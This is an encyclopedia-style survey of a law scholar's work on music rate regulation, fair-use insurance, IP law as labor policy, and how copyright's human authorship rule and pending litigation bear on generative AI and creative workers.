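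Publishers say that judges hold royalties below the market rate. Tang answered in 2022 that this market is not competitive. In the Pandora case, the judge found that Sony had used its size to charge 25 percent more than the prevailing rate. The Songwriters Guild of America also opposed withdrawal, because confidential deals would keep songwriters from learning what publishers were paid.

Doug Lichtman, Tang's colleague at UCLA, identifies a different problem. A streaming service needs two rights for each song, one in the composition and one in the recording, and neither is useful without the other. Suppose a service can afford to spend 70 cents of each dollar on music, and a judge cuts the composition's share from 15 cents to 10. The record label negotiates freely and knows that the service has five cents to spare, so it can ask for them. Regulating one price may then just move money from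 publishers to labels. Lichtman thanks both Noti-Victor and Tang for comments and does not present this as an attack on their proposal. His argument arguably supports wider regulation, provided it covers both rights.

The proposal fits less easily with what Tang wrote two years earlier, in 2022. She recommended class actions then partly because they would not need a court to supervise rates indefinitely. She also observed that scholars could not agree on who should qualify for a court-set license or how to calculate the fee. Those questions would be harder to answer for films and books than for songs, because ASCAP and BMI already sell one license for an entire catalog of songs.

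### Insuring fair use

Tang's most recent work in this group is *Ex Ante Copyright*, an essay forthcoming in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*. It is about content liability insurance, which covers film producers and others if someone sues over their work. Such insurance is a way to deal with uncertainty without changing copyright law. Insurers have to judge the risk ex ante, or before the event, whereas courts rule on fair use afterward.

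Insurers used to want a license for any borrowed material. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Tang on Ex Ante Copyright* (2026), they are increasingly willing to rely on fair use when issuing policies.

Suppose a documentary maker wants to use a news clip, and a lawyer puts the chance of losing a lawsuit at 2 percent. Losing would cost $300,000, so the expected loss is $6,000. The film may well be worth more than that, but a small producer will probably cut the clip anyway if a $300,000 bill would bankrupt them. An insurer that covers 100 such films can expect to pay for about two losses, or $600,000, which it can recover by charging each producer $6,000 plus a share of its costs. Tang had worried about this kind of film project in *Against Fair Use*.

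People with insurance tend to take more risks, an effect known as moral hazard. Insurers normally try to reduce it, since nobody benefits when drivers become careless. Tang argues that some moral hazard may be good in creative work, because it offsets the excessive caution that uncertain law produces. She also suggests that the optimal level of infringement is above zero. Preventing every infringement would mean giving up every use that might infringe, including many that a court would have allowed.

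The optimum is hard to find because much of the cost falls on people who aren't party to the policy. A photographer whose picture appears in an insured film is paid only if they notice the use, can afford to sue, and win the case. Insurance also doesn't help an artist who can't afford the premium or the legal opinion the insurer may require.

Insurance also gives private companies another say over which uses go ahead. Tang objected to that kind of control in *Privatizing Copyright*, where platforms and labels had written fair use out of their contracts. Insurers are accepting fair use, which may be why she is more hopeful here, though she says the insurance must be "designed correctly". An insurer can tighten its terms after a few expensive losses, and a producer who then can't get cover would again have to buy a license or cut the clip.

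## Work on generative AI and creative workers

The licenses, settlements and insurance policies that Tang wrote about from 2022 onward are mostly arrangements between companies. The people who write the songs and scripts usually work for one of those companies or have sold it their rights. In *Intellectual Property Law as Labor Policy*, Tang (2025) argues that intellectual property (IP) law, which includes copyright, patents and trade secrets, has long functioned as a kind of labor law because it divides money and control between creative workers and the firms that hire them.

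### Output and the people who produce it

The usual American justification for copyright is utilitarian. A novel takes a long time to write and costs almost nothing to copy, so without exclusive rights fewer people could afford to write one and the public would have fewer novels. On this view, authors matter because they produce things. If a large company or a machine can produce more, the theory gives no reason to prefer the author. Tang finds the same gap in theories that base IP on an author's labor or personality. They explain why someone should own a finished work but barely address wages or bargaining power.

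She also argues that the focus on output has made mergers easy to defend. Large firms say that creative work is risky and that a bigger company can spread its losses over more projects. In little more than a decade, the number of major record labels fell from four to three, major film studios from six to five, and dominant book publishers from ten to five. Tang doubts that firms need size to manage risk, since film studios already pass much of it to outside investors by recovering their own costs first. Her claim that IP theory helped cause the consolidation is harder to establish, because US airlines and hospitals also merged over the same period.

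Generative AI makes the gap harder to ignore. If exclusive rights exist to cover the cost of creating, and AI cuts that cost, then the theory implies that society needs less copyright. Law professors Mark Lemley and Dan Burk have drawn roughly that conclusion. The theory leaves the loss of a screenwriter's job outside its scope.

Tang interviewed screenwriters, lawyers who represent them, and executives at studios and talent agencies for the article, some of them during the 2023 writers' strike. The Writers Guild of America walked out that May mainly over residuals, the payments writers receive when a studio reuses their work, and AI became a central issue as the strike went on. One writer on a hit television show told her that copyright was irrelevant to his job because the studio owned everything, and Tang pointed out that copyright law was the reason it did. She doesn't say how many people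 she interviewed, and she uses the conversations more as background than as evidence.

### How IP law governs work

Tang identifies four ways in which IP law acts as labor policy. One is to organize creative labor by rewarding firms for bringing many contributors together. In 2013, for example, a federal appeals court held that Marvel owned the drawings that the comic book artist Jack Kirby had made for it as a freelancer, because Marvel had prompted and supervised the work and taken on financial risk. The court acknowledged that the arrangement had underpaid him. Courts similarly look for a film's author among its producers and directors, not its costumers and hairstylists. Tang accepts that nobody could release a film if every contributor owned a piece of it, but observes that ownership always goes to whoever already has the most power.

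IP law also allocates rights directly. The first US copyright statute, in 1790, protected only authors. The 1909 act treated an employer as the author of a work made for hire. The 1976 act applies that label to what employees create in their jobs and to some commissioned work, including contributions to films. The Copyright Office does not publish the share of registered works that are made for hire, so Tang points to patents, more than 90 percent of which went to corporations in 2020. The comparison is loose, because a patent requires an expensive application and copyright arises automatically.

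The termination right favors individual authors by letting them take back a copyright they signed away, generally after 35 years. Congress recognized that authors often sell before anyone knows what the work is worth. The right does not cover works made for hire. When Victor Miller tried to reclaim his screenplay for *Friday the 13th*, the production company argued that he had been its employee. Labor law treated him as one for the purposes of union bargaining, but in 2021 an appeals court ruled that copyright law has its own, narrower definition, and Miller won. Tang cites the case to show that copyright law has its own test for who counts as an employee. The case also shows a danger in her approach, because Miller would have lost the screenplay if the court had treated him as an employee.

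Her third example is job changes. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, which bar people from joining a rival, but employers there can still sue departing staff for taking trade secrets. Some courts have stopped people from starting a new job on the theory that they would inevitably disclose trade secrets. Tang's main illustration is Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google for Uber in 2016 and later faced 33 criminal charges of trade secret theft. He pleaded guilty to one, so his case is a poor example of a law that punishes people merely for leaving. Tang also expected a 2024 federal ban on noncompetes to push more employers toward trade secret claims, but a Texas judge threw out the ban before it took effect.

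Tang's argument about AI is based on how IP law creates demand for writers. A studio pays for a script because it can own the script and earn money from it for decades. The Writers Guild bargains for part of that value through residuals and "separated rights", which let writers keep the rights to some uses of their original stories.

### Authors and a publishing merger

A company with monopsony power can underpay its suppliers even if its customers notice no difference. Suppose three publishers want the same novel and would pay at most $500,000, $450,000 and $300,000 for it. Bidding against each other, they drive the author's advance to just over $450,000. If the two highest bidders merge, their remaining rival drops out at $300,000 and the author gets only slightly more than that, though readers may pay the same price for the book.

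The Justice Department made this kind of argument when Penguin Random House, owned by Bertelsmann, tried to buy Simon & Schuster. In *United States v. Bertelsmann* (2022), a federal judge blocked the merger because it would probably have lowered advances for books that publishers expected to sell very well. The judge did not need to find that books would become more expensive. The merged company would have had 49 percent of the market for publishing rights to expected top sellers, more than twice its closest competitor's share. Together, those two companies would have had 74 percent, and the top four 91 percent.

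Tang takes the case as proof that publishers and authors can have opposite interests. The legal scholar Robert Merges had argued that large companies are indispensable to creative professionals because they employ so many of them. The publishers similarly told the court that the merger would bring efficiencies, but the judge found no verified evidence of them.

The ruling is good evidence that authors can suffer when publishers merge, but the market at issue covered the authors with the most bargaining power, so it is weaker evidence about a novelist with a $10,000 advance and one interested publisher. Tang may be right that IP theorists need to stop treating authors and publishers as one group, but the judge reached the result under ordinary antitrust law, without help from IP theory.

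### Why a studio would still hire a writer

A studio needs copyright to stop others from copying its films and to sell sequels and merchandise based on them. Under the human authorship requirement, a script written entirely by AI has no copyright, so a studio that wants to own its script must hire a writer. Without this requirement, the studio could own an AI-written script, and writers would lose one of their few sources of bargaining power. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, told the Copyright Office in 2023 that works made by entering prompts should be able to qualify for copyright.

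Tang considers the usual defenses of the human authorship requirement weak. The Copyright Act doesn't expressly say that an author must be human. In 2023 a district judge refused copyright for an image that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, said his AI system had made on its own. The judge relied partly on the word "person" in the 1909 act, but that act also counted corporate employers as authors. Another defense is that machines don't need an incentive to create, though the companies that invest in them might. Some scholars say that authorship requires a mind or an intention to communicate, but a corporation has neither. Tang would instead defend the rule as a deliberate choice to protect workers from firms, like the termination right.

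The rule's legal basis became firmer shortly before her article appeared, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision against Thaler in March 2025. The court relied on the statute as a whole, which ties the length of copyright to the author's life and provides for the author's heirs. It also answered the point about corporations. The current act says that an employer "is considered" the author, and the court read this as giving employers an author's rights without calling them authors. Because the court's reasoning does not depend on protecting jobs, Tang's would matter most if Congress were deciding whether to keep the rule.

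Her argument is less secure for work that mixes human and AI material, as most commercial work probably will. The Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not give a person enough control to be an author, but that people can own what they add, including creative edits and arrangements. It had already applied this approach to the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, registering the text and the arrangement but not the individual images that the AI system Midjourney generated.

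A studio could therefore have AI draft a script and pay one writer to revise it. The studio would own the writer's changes, and rivals could in principle copy the rest. But they would have to work out which lines the AI wrote, and the human direction and camerawork would give the finished film further protection. The human authorship requirement secures some human contribution but not any particular number of jobs, so a studio could cut most of its artists and still own the film. In 2023 the DreamWorks cofounder Jeffrey Katzenberg said that an animated film used to take 500 artists five years, and predicted that within three years it would take less than a tenth of that.

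The rule does even less for workers whose customers don't need to own the work. Tang describes how Spotify commissioned wordless mood music from little-known musicians, possibly at a lower cost than other songs. A service that only wants pleasant music for a playlist may not care whether competitors can copy it, so it could switch to AI music and lose little.

The Writers Guild's 2023 contract does more for its members than copyright does. Under it, AI cannot write or rewrite literary material, and companies cannot use AI output to undermine a writer's credit or rights. Tang could reply that the union had the leverage to win these terms partly because the studios needed human authors. But the contract covers only companies that signed it, which leaves out most novelists, illustrators and journalists.

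Lemley has predicted that refusing all protection to AI-generated content is "unlikely to be politically sustainable." Mixed works may help the rule survive, because studios that can own most of an AI-assisted film have less reason to lobby against it. But letting studios own that much also makes the rule less useful to writers. Ryan Abbott and Elizabeth Rothman object that it is socially wasteful to make a studio hire an artist if AI can do the job better and more cheaply. Tang answers that efficiency should not be the only goal of IP law, which is a reason to help displaced artists, but not necessarily through copyright.

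### Online creators as gig workers

Tang (2026), in *Creative Labor and Platform Capitalism*, applies the idea of creative labor to people who make a living on YouTube, TikTok and similar platforms. Tang thinks that, largely because of YouTube, online creators no longer fit the description given by legal scholars of the early internet, who imagined them as amateurs who became freer by sharing their work without pay. After Google bought YouTube in 2006, the site began to share advertising revenue with popular users, keeping 45 cents of each dollar. Fear of copyright trouble still kept advertisements off most videos, and in 2009 fewer than 5 percent were eligible. Licenses with record labels and other copyright owners later removed much of this obstacle, and making videos became an occupation.

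Tang compares these creators to Uber drivers. They have no employer to provide health insurance or job security, they depend on a few dominant platforms, and those platforms profit from their data. YouTube can "demonetize" a video, so that its maker no longer receives advertising money. Creators trying to organize a union complained that YouTube sent notices without telling them which rule they had broken or where in the video. Meta, Tang's former employer, has said that it used public Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI models.

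She sees work becoming less secure in older creative industries as well. Television studios used to hire seven or eight writers for a season of 22 episodes, but a streaming series may hire two or three for a few weeks. Under the Writers Guild rates she cites, the first network rerun of an hour-long show pays $24,558, while a year on a major streaming service pays $18,115. She also cites a study by Xiang Hui and colleagues, who looked at Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, affected freelancers had 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. Those early results are weak evidence of the effect of today's much more capable systems.

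The comparison with drivers has limits. A driver earns nothing more from a ride once it is over, but an old video can keep making money, and its maker usually owns the copyright and can post it elsewhere. Tang replies that creators can't easily take their audience with them. TikTok creators who challenged a US ban on the app told a court they had far fewer followers on other platforms.

She concludes that creators need regulation that corrects their weak bargaining position, not more property rights. Her examples include support for collective bargaining and a California law that restricts contracts letting a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica. She contrasts the California law with laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which expands property rights in a person's voice and likeness. If performers can transfer such rights, a record label or studio may insist on getting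 them. She doesn't resolve a legal problem with collective bargaining. Federal labor law protects bargaining by employees, but most online creators are independent contractors, who can violate antitrust law if they agree on prices.

### More rights or better bargaining

A year earlier, Tang had suggested that stronger copyright for individual authors might be a "salutary check" on large firms, since authors would have something to sell. This sounds like the remedy she rejects in 2026, and it is more optimistic about copyright than *Copyright's Techno-Pessimist Creep*, where she expected stronger rights to benefit mainly large corporations.

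The two labor articles are easier to reconcile than those statements suggest. The 2025 article does not favor stronger rights in general, and the 2026 article takes no position on whether there should be more or less copyright overall. The human authorship requirement helps writers by denying property to a studio that replaces them with AI, not by giving them new property. The termination right helps because an author can use it after making a bad deal. A right that authors can sign away at the outset is much less useful, as work made for hire shows. Users of Instagram and TikTok also grant the platform a royalty-free license when they upload, so their copyright gives them little leverage against it. Stronger rights for authors would check firms mainly if authors could keep or recover those rights, a condition Tang does not spell out.

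Parker and Goldenfein (2025) take the labor argument further in *Labor not property*, which cites Tang and urges musicians to make claims on AI companies as workers instead of copyright owners. They expect that if AI companies had to license music for training, record labels would collect most of the money and musicians would have to accept whatever terms the labels offered. *A Law and Political Economy of Intellectual Property* argues more generally that because one person's use of a song doesn't prevent another's, creators have a claim to adequate pay but no direct claim to exclude other people. It also warns that exclusive rights tend to keep expanding. This reasoning challenges Tang's 2025 article, in which writers' bargaining power depends on a studio's ability to exclude others from the script.

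Tang's contrast between authors who sue AI companies and large firms that welcome AI was also too sharp. As Parker and Goldenfein note, the three major record labels sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney a year later. Large copyright owners apparently want to use AI themselves while charging others for training on their catalogs, so their interests still differ from those of the people they employ.

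Tang questions the argument that AI training takes only statistical patterns from works, not the expression that copyright protects. She points out that companies also collect personal data for its patterns, and that privacy scholars responded by rethinking privacy law rather than declaring the practice outside it. She wants copyright scholars to rethink copyright law in the same way, but leaves the details to a separate paper. Noti-Victor and Tang (2026) addressed copyright and AI for a general audience in *The Secret Weapon Against AI Dominance*, published in *The Atlantic* in April 2026.

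US courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work requires permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one said such copying will often be illegal. It also reports that in September 2026 an appeals court rejected a fair use defense for a legal search tool, which the court distinguished from generative AI. Authors Alliance reported that combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026.

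Anthropic settled a separate class action over pirated books for $1.5 billion. Unlike the settlements that Tang recommended in 2022, this one pays for past copying but does not license future training.
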